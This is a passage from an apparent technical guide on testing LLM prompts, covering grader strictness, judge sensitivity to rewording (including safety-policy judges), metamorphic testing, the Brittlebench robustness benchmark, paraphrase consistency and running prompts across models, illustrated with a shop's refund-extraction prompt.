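If software reads the output, an answer in the wrong form is a failure, even if an LLM judge would accept it. So the shop's developer needs one grader that reads the output exactly as the payment program does and another that checks only the amount. If rewording the prompt changes only the first grader's results, forcing the output into a fixed format should solve the problem. If it changes the second grader's results, customers could receive the wrong amount.

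More recent models can also be sensitive to prompt changes in ways that grading doesn't explain. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognise contract clauses in which one party promises not to sue. The model got 53.9% of 154 cases right with a standard prompt that included worked examples, and 92.9% with a simpler prompt that left them out. Strict grading can't explain the lower score, because the model answered "yes" to almost everything with the first prompt. However, examples carry information, so removing them changes more than the format.

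*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that the accuracy of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models varied by up to 15 points across phrasings of the same questions. To address this, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on many different instructions for the same tasks, which roughly halved the variation. Those instructions differed in required answer format as well as wording, and a text pattern extracted each answer, so some of the original variation could have come from answers in the wrong format.

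Two recent reviews, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, both say that training models to follow instructions raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to wording and formatting largely intact. They base this on studies from 2024 and 2025, not on new measurements of the latest models, so they can make the evidence for this claim look stronger than it is.

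The best models of late 2026 are still not completely consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the top five models averaged 85.8% when they had to get every repeat of four similar questions right, compared with 96–98% on single tries. However, that test varied the questions, not the instructions. For capable models with a good grader, rewording the instructions probably changes the average score very little, but a developer still can't assume that every answer will stay the same.

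If a prompt is brittle, the developer can choose the version that works best. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models by their best instruction when building one particular application. The highest of ten scores is usually partly due to luck, so the developer should test that version again on new inputs. Finding out why the versions perform differently may be more useful. Underspecified prompts tend to be more sensitive to wording, so adding a missing requirement could help more than finding a lucky phrase.

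### LLM judges as prompts under test

Hua and colleagues got steadier results by using an LLM judge, but the judge has a prompt of its own. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested 25 judges on 880 items, including statements to check, summaries to rate and pairs of answers to compare. Each item came with two wordings of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The judges saw each wording twice, so the researchers could subtract ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording:

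loss from rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

| What the judge had to do | Average loss from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

The researchers had decided that anything below two points was too small to matter. Judges from one company tend to behave alike, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the losses on coherence and truth were clearly above that threshold.

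The coherence ratings changed the most, partly because there were more answers to choose from, and most of the changes were of a single point. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" or "low", the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Pass-or-fail criteria are therefore better than ratings for a developer who needs repeatable verdicts. But a yes-or-no answer can hide a judge's uncertainty, so a consistent verdict may still be poorly founded.

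Model size didn't predict stability within the one family the researchers compared. Among the judges with reliable measurements on all four tasks, the newest Gemini model was the most stable, but the recent Llama 4 Scout was the least stable. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models.

Rewording can seem to matter less when a judge is inconsistent even on identical prompts, because there is less agreement to lose. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on identical prompts dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its loss on coherence from rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. The researchers therefore ignored any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

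### Safety policies

The stakes are higher when a judge decides whether an AI agent behaved safely. Weng and colleagues gave judges records of agents' actions and a written policy, and asked for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". They kept the records the same and rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

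| Judge | Changed verdicts when nothing changed | Additional changes after rewording | Changes from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, changing an additional 6.4% and 9.1% of verdicts. In one case, the judge rated an agent's refusal of a clearly illegal request unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front. The second verdict was correct, so the rewording exposed an error that repeated runs had not exposed.

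Rewording can also affect whether software can read a verdict. Gemini 3 Flash returned broken JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons after a rewrite. The table leaves these out, but if each one counts as a change, the figure for rewording rises from 7.6% to 26.6%. The higher figure is more relevant to a team whose software reads the verdicts.

Weng and colleagues' results suggest that the judges respond more strongly to changes in what the policy says than to changes in how it is worded. Switching to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, whereas rewording had a much smaller effect. This seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that the judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength and can't tell them apart. Wording still has some influence, which matters most when two agents have similar safety scores.

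GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five models, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on an unchanged rerun, which is better evidence of random inconsistency than of sensitivity to wording. The researchers still rate it as fragile, largely because 31% of its changes were on clear cases where the rewrite kept the meaning. But about half the cases in that analysis were clear, and three of the five types of rewrite kept the meaning, so random changes would give a figure of about 30%.

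A judge that is reliable under one policy may not be under another. Among the four smaller judges, rewording affected GPT-5.4-mini the least under the first policy but the most under a second. Different judges also seldom changed their verdicts on the same cases. A developer therefore has to test a judge with the instructions it will be given, because a published reliability score may not apply to them.

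### Changes beyond wording

Developers often change more than the wording of a judge's prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge to compare two models' answers to 500 requests under eight sets of instructions. Repeating the default set changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) for 21.2% of requests. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes went in both directions. They were most common where the judge initially had little preference.

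Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed an additional 6.7% of outcomes but barely affected the overall score. Those changes aren't necessarily brittleness, because different criteria can justify different verdicts. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning changed an additional 28.2% of outcomes, mostly by turning wins into ties, and lowered the score by about four points. It also made the judge far more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. This version left out some other instructions too, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Even so, a developer who chooses a judge's prompt for repeatability alone could end up with a judge that can't distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

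Other studies of judges' prompts are too small to support firm conclusions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for one judge and seven of ten for another. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge of whether database queries matched what users had asked for. Across five versions of the instructions, its agreement with people, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The study calls the judge stable because the margins of error overlapped. But with only 234 cases those margins were wide, so the study could easily have missed a difference that matters in practice.

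### Stable judges that ignore their instructions

A judge's verdicts can also be stable because the content of its prompt has little effect on them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same after an edit that leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and must change after a small edit that alters that quality. The judges it tested did far better on the first condition than on the second. Rewording tests check only for stability, so they would miss this weakness.

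*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found the same kind of problem when it reversed the meaning of grading criteria and most verdicts stayed the same. The safety judges responded much more strongly when their policy became lenient. The studies used different judges and tasks, so a developer can't use them to predict how a particular judge will behave.

Suppose the shop uses an LLM judge to check whether each output names a currency. The developer can test the judge quickly with twenty outputs, ten that name a currency and ten that don't. The developer can write the criterion in three ways that mean the same thing, then add a fourth version that reverses it, so that an output passes only if it does not name a currency. Each output should get the same verdict under the first three versions and the opposite verdict under the fourth. If an output passes under all four, the judge is probably responding to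 something other than the currency, such as how tidy the output looks.

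## Varying the inputs

The shop's refund prompt may stay the same, but the emails it is used on vary. Some customers make typing mistakes, some paste in text with odd spacing, and different customers word the same request differently. To test how this variation affects the outputs, a developer keeps the instructions fixed, changes the incoming text in controlled ways and compares the results.

Testers can often find errors by comparing outputs, without knowing the right answer. If "Please refund the $40 I paid" and "Please refnud the $40 I paid" produce different amounts, at least one is wrong.

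### Metamorphic relations

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

*R_i*(*x*₁, …, *x_n*) ⇒ *R_o*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x_n*))

Here *f* is the system under test and *x*₁ to *x_n* are two or more inputs. If the relation *R_i* holds between the inputs, the relation *R_o* should hold between the outputs. A test fails when *R_i* holds but *R_o* does not. In practice, the tester alters an existing input (the *source input*) to make a *follow-up input*. With a language model, the tester changes only the incoming text, because changing the instructions too would make the outputs hard to compare.

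Here are two relations for the refund prompt:

- If the follow-up email gives a different customer name, both fields of the output stay the same: *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁).
- If the follow-up email doubles every sum of money, the amount doubles: amount(*x*₂) = 2 × amount(*x*₁).

A prompt can satisfy both relations and still be useless. If the amount were always 0, it would stay at 0 when the name changed or the sums doubled, as the relations require. Satisfying a relation shows only that the outputs are consistent with each other, not that they are right.

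A relation that requires the output to change can also expose a hidden assumption. Suppose the developer decides that changing "$40" to "€40" should change the output. The refund prompt will fail this test on every email, because its output has no place for a currency. However, the developer will only write this test if they have already thought about currencies.

Whether a relation is valid depends on the task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". This should leave the label "positive" unchanged, but if the output were a score, it could reasonably go up. Cho and colleagues point out the same problem with replacing "great" with "superb".

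### From route finding to airline tweets

The method comes from testing ordinary software. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers usually set a test aside once the program passes it, although the program may still contain errors. They proposed using the passed tests to make new ones.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the two ends and run the program again. If the route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the distance from A to B. Either check can reveal an error even if nobody knows the true distance.

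Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea to language software with CheckList, a testing method and tool. A tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling typos, names or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, and a *directional expectation test* makes one that should shift the output in a known direction. Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text.

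The researchers tried CheckList on commercial programs that rate how positive a text is, using tweets sent to airlines. Changing a place name, such as Cuba to Canada, changed the result from Google's program in 20.8% of tests. Adding a remark such as "You are lame" noticeably raised Google's score in 34.6% of tests, though it should never make a tweet more positive. In a separate study of people who build language software, those with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

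Those failure rates are for software from 2019, which companies had built for a single task. The same types of test apply to prompts with little change.

### A trial with half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for metamorphic relations about language and found 191, covering 24 tasks. They programmed 36 of these relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a smaller open model. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things.

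On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests, with GPT-4 doing best at 14%. The rate depended heavily on the relation:

| Change to the input | Expected output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Add spaces | Same | 12% |
| Add keyboard mistakes | Same | 21% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
| Remove key words | Different | 39% |
| Swap two things with a one-way relationship | Opposite relationship | 80% |

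In the last row, for example, a model that describes Charles II as the son of Charles I should describe Charles I as the father of Charles II. The researchers list this relation among the most useful because it produced many violations and few false alarms. A developer who only checks that outputs stay the same would miss these failures.

Many violations elsewhere were false alarms. The researchers checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common problem was altering the input too much or too little. In one case, the tool misspelled "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" as "apitpul", which few people would recognise. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs that were different but both correct. For example, Charles II was both his father's son and his successor. Taking 62% of the 18% suggests a true failure rate of about 11%, but this is a rough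 estimate because the hand-checked sample gave equal weight to common and rare kinds of violation.

The researchers had correct answers for the source inputs, so they could also see what metamorphic testing misses. The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Source output correct | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

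Only 10 of the 37 wrong source outputs violated the relation. A model that makes a mistake on a passage will often make the same mistake on the altered version. In 11% of tests, the source output was correct but the relation was still violated, usually because the model made a mistake on the altered input. A test set with correct answers only for the original inputs would have missed those mistakes.

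Some violations were also due to chance. The researchers reran every failed test nine more times, and 62% of them failed in at least six of the ten runs. They conclude that randomness isn't a major concern. That seems generous, since the other 38% failed in at most half of the runs. A developer should repeat a failed test before trying to fix anything.

### LLMorph

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes the software behind the trial, which the team released. A user gives LLMorph a model, a list of unlabelled inputs, a task prompt and a choice of relations. The tool alters each input, runs the prompt on both versions, compares the outputs and writes a report that includes every pair and whether it satisfied the relation.

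In one test, the input was a passage saying that "the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", followed by a question about which features glaciers form. The prompt told GPT-4o to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown" at first, but wrote "cirque" after LLMorph inserted random spaces. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage doesn't mention that, so "unknown" was the right answer. The two answers should have been the same, so LLMorph could report the fault without determining which was right.

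Ordinary code makes the simple alterations, and a language model makes harder ones such as paraphrases. The default is the model under test, but a different model would be safer, since a model may handle its own phrasing more easily.

For free text, LLMorph uses a small model to score how similar two outputs are. By default, two outputs count as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.4, so a pair that scores 0.6 counts as a violation whether the tester expected the outputs to match or to differ. The comparison can therefore be wrong. Depending on the task and relation, between 0% and 70% of the violations were false alarms. In the task with three fixed labels, no false alarms came from comparing outputs. This is encouraging for the refund prompt, because a script can compare a true-or-false value and a number exactly.

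In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system being tested and tracking the failure rate over time. A steady level of false alarms then does little harm, because the developer is looking for changes in the rate.

### The four families in Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta and two universities published in March 2026 and revised in October, measures how much accuracy falls when the input gets messier. It alters the questions in existing tests without changing the correct answers. It uses four families of alterations, and the table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

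| Family | What changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing small words, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional remark or explanatory rewording | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrasing | New words, new sentence structure or a free rewrite | 0.4 | 5.7 |

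Each figure is for the most harmful alteration in its family, so it overstates the typical effect. Claude's accuracy fell 6.5 points when random runs of spaces broke up the text, but 4.3 points with typos and only 0.2 with spaces around punctuation. The average loss across all six word-level alterations was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Padding the text with spaces or blank lines raised Claude's accuracy by a point or more.

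The typos were also much denser than in normal writing. Each word had a 50% chance of being selected, and each letter in a selected word had a 50% chance of a typo. On two open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos increased, so one or two typos in an email should lower it much less.

The figures are imprecise because they average only six tests. The 95% confidence interval for the word-level loss runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The researchers used GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting to save money, and it might have done better with more reasoning. Both models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

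### Did the questions keep their meaning?

To check that the altered questions still had the same answers, the researchers focused on the four riskiest alterations: typos, missing small words, merged words and split words. An LLM judge examined 2,400 altered questions and found that only five (0.2%) had lost something essential. These failures included a split that broke up "greater than" and a deletion that removed "of" from a statement about quantities.

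That figure is probably too high. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with the judge in 94% of cases. The judge accepted almost every question, so the experts must have rejected most of the remaining 6%. If around 6% of the altered questions were damaged, that could explain much of a four-point fall.

Some alterations can change the meaning of the input as well as add noise. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes reduced the accuracy of Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied split words such as "numbe r" into its programs, which then didn't run. It could have rejoined them, but a space inside a name changes what code means, so the drop in accuracy isn't good evidence of brittleness. A similar problem could affect any prompt that has the model copy text from its input, such as an order number.

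### Rankings and reasoning

Messy inputs can also change which model looks best. The researchers ranked six open models on each test before and after each alteration, and the order changed in 63% of cases. This counts any change, including a swap between two models that were nearly tied. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, better measures the size of the changes. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. The average was 0.91 when the researchers added spaces around punctuation, little more than one such swap, but 0.63 when they padded the question with blank lines.

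Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but typos hurt its accuracy almost as much. Across three of the most harmful word-level alterations, the average loss fell from 2.79 points to 2.38. Messy questions also led to worse reasoning, which may explain why writing it out did so little to offset the typos.

The same three alterations lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. The two analyses weight the tests differently, which could explain the gap. But the second analysis also left out questions where a program couldn't find the final answer in the output, so part of the larger loss may come from the kind of grading failure Hua and colleagues described.

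Real emails can be messy in several ways at once. In one experiment, applying two alterations in a row to questions for a small Qwen model reduced its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either alteration alone.

### Separating hard inputs from sensitive ones

*Brittlebench* separates the effect of hard questions from the effect of wording by splitting the variance of the results. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the item (a question or an email) and *P* the version of it. Then

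Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

The first term measures how much average accuracy differs between items, and the second measures how much results vary between versions of the same item. Dividing the second term by the total gives the share of variance that comes from wording, which the researchers call the brittleness score.

Suppose the shop's developer has four emails and writes five versions of each:

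| Email | Correct versions | Share correct, *p* | Variance within the email, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 20 outputs, 13 (65%) are correct, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The average of the last column is 0.24 / 4 = 0.06. Wording therefore accounts for 26% of the variance (0.06 / 0.2275), and the remaining 0.1675 comes from differences between the emails. Email D needs a better prompt or a better model, and email C needs a prompt that works with different phrasing.

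The 26% is an upper bound if the developer ran each version only once. The model might have a 60% chance of getting email C right however the customer words it, and three correct outputs out of five would then be luck. Running each version several times would separate luck from the effect of wording. Brittlebench attributes roughly half the variance to wording for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, but these figures are also upper bounds because it used one run per version.

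A high score doesn't necessarily mean a bad prompt. If the four emails had 5, 5, 5 and 4 correct versions, accuracy would rise to 95%, but the share of variance due to wording would also rise, to 84% (0.04 / 0.0475), because hardly any other errors would be left. The score also rises if the tester chooses harsher alterations, so comparing two prompts is fair only if both are tested on the same set of versions.

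### Right once or right every time

Misspelled questions are an extreme test, and fluent rewordings are closer to what most customers send. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that each asked for the same thing as the original. The researchers dropped paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, and a second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged 92% to 98% of them to have the same meaning, depending on the question set.

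Average accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, but individual questions were less stable. The worst case was the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Its result on the original wording differed from its majority result across the versions for 23% of questions. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 4.9% on MATH-500 and 3.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

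For factual questions, these figures include changes that didn't affect correctness, because "not attempted" was a third possible result. Qwen 3 1.7B had the same accuracy before and after paraphrasing on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the result changed for 23% of the questions. By the researchers' other figures, only about half of those changes were between right and wrong, and the rest were between a wrong answer and no answer.

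Splitting the flip rate by direction helps explain why averages hide such changes. On GSM8K, 1.9% of the questions that GPT-4.1 first got right became wrong by majority, and 22.4% of those it first got wrong became right. It first got 940 of the 1,000 questions right, so it lost about 18 correct answers and gained about 13, and accuracy barely changed.

The researchers also calculate a looser and a stricter kind of accuracy. *Correct-on-any* accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one version, and *correct-on-all* accuracy is the share it gets right in every version. In the example of the four emails, correct-on-any accuracy is 3 out of 4 and correct-on-all accuracy is 2 out of 4. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the GSM8K questions right in their original wording, but 70.0% right in every version.

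Faulty paraphrases probably explain some of that 24-point gap. People disagreed with 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases they checked, and each question had about eight. If the errors are independent, about 47% of questions have at least one paraphrase that means something different (1 − 0.924⁸), and a question fails if the model gets any version wrong. Adding versions can also lower correct-on-all accuracy but never raise it, so any quoted figure depends partly on the number of versions.

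The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as an additional checker of the paraphrases, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The share of questions with a changed result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Because the gap between Llama 3 8B and the GPT models remained, the researchers conclude that the strictness of the check makes no difference to their findings. However, the stricter check removed a third to a half of the measured instability for the stronger models. Bad paraphrases distort the measurement most when the model itself makes few mistakes.

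Reasoning helped more here than in Brittlebench, though unevenly. For Qwen 3 32B, it raised correct-on-all accuracy from 44.1% to 69.8% on TruthfulQA and from 76.7% to 93.6% on MATH-500. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 71.1%, perhaps because reasoning can't make up for a faulty paraphrase.

### Does one right answer show knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that gets one version right must have the relevant knowledge, because it is very unlikely to guess a name or a number by chance. This is reasonable for open questions, but not for the "refund_requested" field, which is either true or false. A coin toss would get at least one of five versions right 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). For such a field, the developer should look only at correct-on-all accuracy.

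The researchers tried to use this hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but the models also declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Such a change would make a program that pays out refunds worse.

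### Which real inputs these tests resemble

Most of the alterations resemble variations in the shop's mail. Customers make typos and leave out words when they write in a hurry on a phone. Text copied from a scanned receipt can have split words and stray spaces, and forwarded messages can have extra quotation marks and blank lines. Some customers add a persona or an emotional remark, such as "As a loyal customer for ten years, I am heartbroken". Paraphrases reflect how different customers word the same request.

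For paraphrases, the resemblance is weaker than it looks. Language models write fluently, and Brittlebench suggests that a model's rewording may even make a question easier by standardising its language. Faghih and colleagues are right to worry that people with less command of a language could get worse answers, but paraphrases from GPT-4.1-mini don't test that. Emails from customers who write in their second language would be a better test.

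Invariance tests also exclude any change that alters the right answer. Brittlebench prevented typos from altering equations, which makes sense for its purpose, but in a shop's mail a typo in an amount can be costly. If a customer types "$400" instead of "$40", the output should contain 400, since that is what the email requests, and only a comparison with the order record could catch the mistake.

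Altering the source inputs doesn't add situations that they lack. If no customer in the shop's test emails asks for two refunds, adding typos or paraphrasing won't create such a request. Nor will it create a long exchange in which the customer changes their mind, or an email that mentions the price only in an attached photograph. The developer could go through a few hundred old emails, note which oddities occur and how often, and use those as the alterations. The developer should add emails with unusual requests as new source inputs.

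## Running the same prompt on other models

A prompt can pass every test because of one model's default behavior. Suppose a shop's model always adds the sums together when a customer asks for two refunds, although the refund prompt doesn't tell it to. The prompt passes its tests anyway, so the results don't show that the rule is missing. A developer can look for such hidden assumptions by running the prompt unchanged on another model (*cross-model transfer*).

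### Why a second model can reveal an assumption

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that a model often keeps to one reading of an unclear prompt across repeated runs. One programming task asked for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text, without explaining what "maximum" meant for such a mixture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. In one test set, 23% to 55% of the tasks with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions led to the same wrong behaviour in all ten attempts.

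A model from another company has had different post-training, so it may interpret the same prompt differently. If it does, the outputs differ and the developer can see that the prompt was open to more than one interpretation.

Running the prompt on a second model exposes a missing requirement only if that model doesn't meet the requirement by default, and models seem to differ in this way. For 65% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues tested, at least one combination of model and prompt reliably met the requirement even though the prompt didn't state it. Overall, though, fewer than half the combinations did so.

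### The procedure

1. Choose at least one other model, preferably from a different company.
2. Run the same prompt on the same inputs, several times each, and use the same grader for every output.
3. Make a table of passes, with a row for each test and a column for each model.
4. Where the models differ, read the outputs before deciding what went wrong.

PromptPex runs its generated tests on several models in a similar way. If the grader is an LLM judge, it should preferably come from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier research showing that judges prefer their own outputs.

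The limit on output length may need to differ between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave the same puzzles to several models. GPT-4o Mini averaged 12 tokens per output, while Muse Spark 1.2 averaged 8,227. A limit chosen for GPT-4o Mini would have cut Muse Spark off long before it gave a move.

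Suppose the developer added the line "Always fill in the amount" to the refund prompt because the first model sometimes left the amount out when an email was long. Here are invented results for that prompt, with ten runs per email.

| Email | Amount the shop wants | Passes, first model | Passes, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please refund the $40 I paid" | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| A request for $40 for a kettle and a $10 delivery fee | 50 | 10 | 0 |
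| Three broken mugs at $12.50 each, one of them already refunded | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| "I want my money back" | null | 10 | 1 |
| "Please refund the 40 I paid", from a customer who paid in euros | 40 euros | 10 | 10 |

These counts come from a grader that checks only the number. A stricter grader, which reads the output exactly as the payment program does, fails every output from the second model because that model puts a *code fence*, a line of three backticks, before and after its JSON.

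### Four explanations for a failure

The prompt may be ambiguous or incomplete. The refund prompt doesn't mention multiple requests, so it permits an output of 40 for the kettle and the delivery fee even though the shop wants 50. *Less Is More* (2026) reports a case from a mobile app that runs small models on the phone. The prompt specified a language for the output, and a model translated the names of the JSON fields along with the text inside them. The instruction allows that reading, but a program that looks for a field called "word" won't find it if the name has been translated.

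The second model may be weaker. The email about the mugs contains everything the model needs, so six passes out of ten suggest it can't do the arithmetic reliably. A failure can also come from both a weak model and an ambiguous prompt. The mobile app's model replaced "word" with the Spanish "palabra" and "hints" with the Portuguese "dicas". It probably applied the language instruction too broadly and also confused the two languages.

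The prompt's wording may compensate for a quirk of the first model. The instruction "Always fill in the amount" corrected that model's tendency to leave amounts out, and it still returns null when an email contains no amount. The second model never had this tendency, so it follows the instruction literally and invents an amount.

The blog post *Automated Prompt Testing* describes a prompt that may have had this problem. The roughly 800-word prompt asked models to notice hidden consequences in technical problems. Its writer had refined it on Claude models, and the blogger tried it on two OpenAI models. On ten everyday questions, GPT-5.2 raised an imaginary concern every time, such as food safety in response to a question about chicken tikka masala, while GPT-5.3-Codex never did. Perhaps Claude needed forceful wording that GPT-5.2 took too literally, or perhaps the prompt didn't make clear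 when to say nothing. The post doesn't report a rerun that would distinguish these explanations.

Finally, the models may have different interfaces or output conventions. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), for example, the small open model Gemma 2 9B answered 1,319 school mathematics questions without producing any valid JSON, because it put every answer inside a code fence. Models can also differ in the markers that separate parts of a conversation. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama 3 has a special role for calling tools that GPT models lack.

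### Telling the explanations apart

When a prompt works on one model but fails on another, the most useful experiment is to state the suspected assumption in the prompt and rerun both models. If the second model now succeeds and the first performs as before, the second could do the task but needed a rule that the prompt had left out and the first model followed by default.

| Suspected cause | What to try | Result that supports it |
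|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or missing instruction | State the assumption | The second model recovers and the first is unchanged |
| Weaker model | State the assumption, then try a stronger model | The second model still fails but the stronger one passes |
| Wording that compensates for a quirk | Delete that wording | The second model recovers and the first gets worse |
| Interface difference | Compare a strict grader with one that checks only the values | Only the strict grader fails the output |

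In the kettle and delivery fee example, the developer adds "If the customer asks for several refunds, give the total". Suppose the second model now passes all ten runs and the first still does. The developer should keep the new line even if the shop never uses the second model, because an update could change the first model's behavior.

The developer should also run the new prompt on emails that already passed. One customer might write, "I paid $40 for a kettle and $15 for a mug, and I want a refund for the kettle." If the first model now returns 55 instead of 40, the new line has made it add in the price of the mug, which the customer only mentioned. A narrower rule, such as "add up only the sums the customer wants back", might fix this.

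For the mugs, the developer could add "Subtract anything the shop has already refunded" to the prompt. If the second model still passes only six or seven times out of ten, the prompt probably isn't the problem. A rise from six to eight wouldn't show that the instruction helped, since ten runs can easily vary that much by chance. The developer could run the email more times or try a stronger model from the same company, which is likely to have a similar interface.

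If deleting the line "Always fill in the amount" fixes the second model's output but makes the first model leave amounts out again, the line was there to correct the first model's omissions. The developer can replace it with the rule the shop wants: "If the email names a sum, give that sum. Otherwise use null." This version may work for both models. If it doesn't, the shop will need a separate prompt for each.

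A model may recover after a sentence is added to the prompt even if the prompt had no gap, because the sentence can also act as a hint. The model might have understood that the customer wanted both sums but stopped after the first, and "give the total" would also help with that. The added sentence should therefore state the requirement without explaining how to work out the answer, and the developer should test it on new emails with two requests.

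### Removing code fences

Format problems are easy to identify, but a single instruction doesn't always fix them. The first prompt for Gemma only asked for a JSON object with two named fields. After an automatic optimiser added rules that included a ban on code blocks, the share of answers that were both correct and usable rose from zero to about 80% on a validation set. In the mobile app, a similar ban still left errors of this kind in about 20–30% of outputs. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which compares nine models, includes a more forceful instruction to start the response with an opening curly bracket, and a prompt that shows the model a correct output and an incorrect one.

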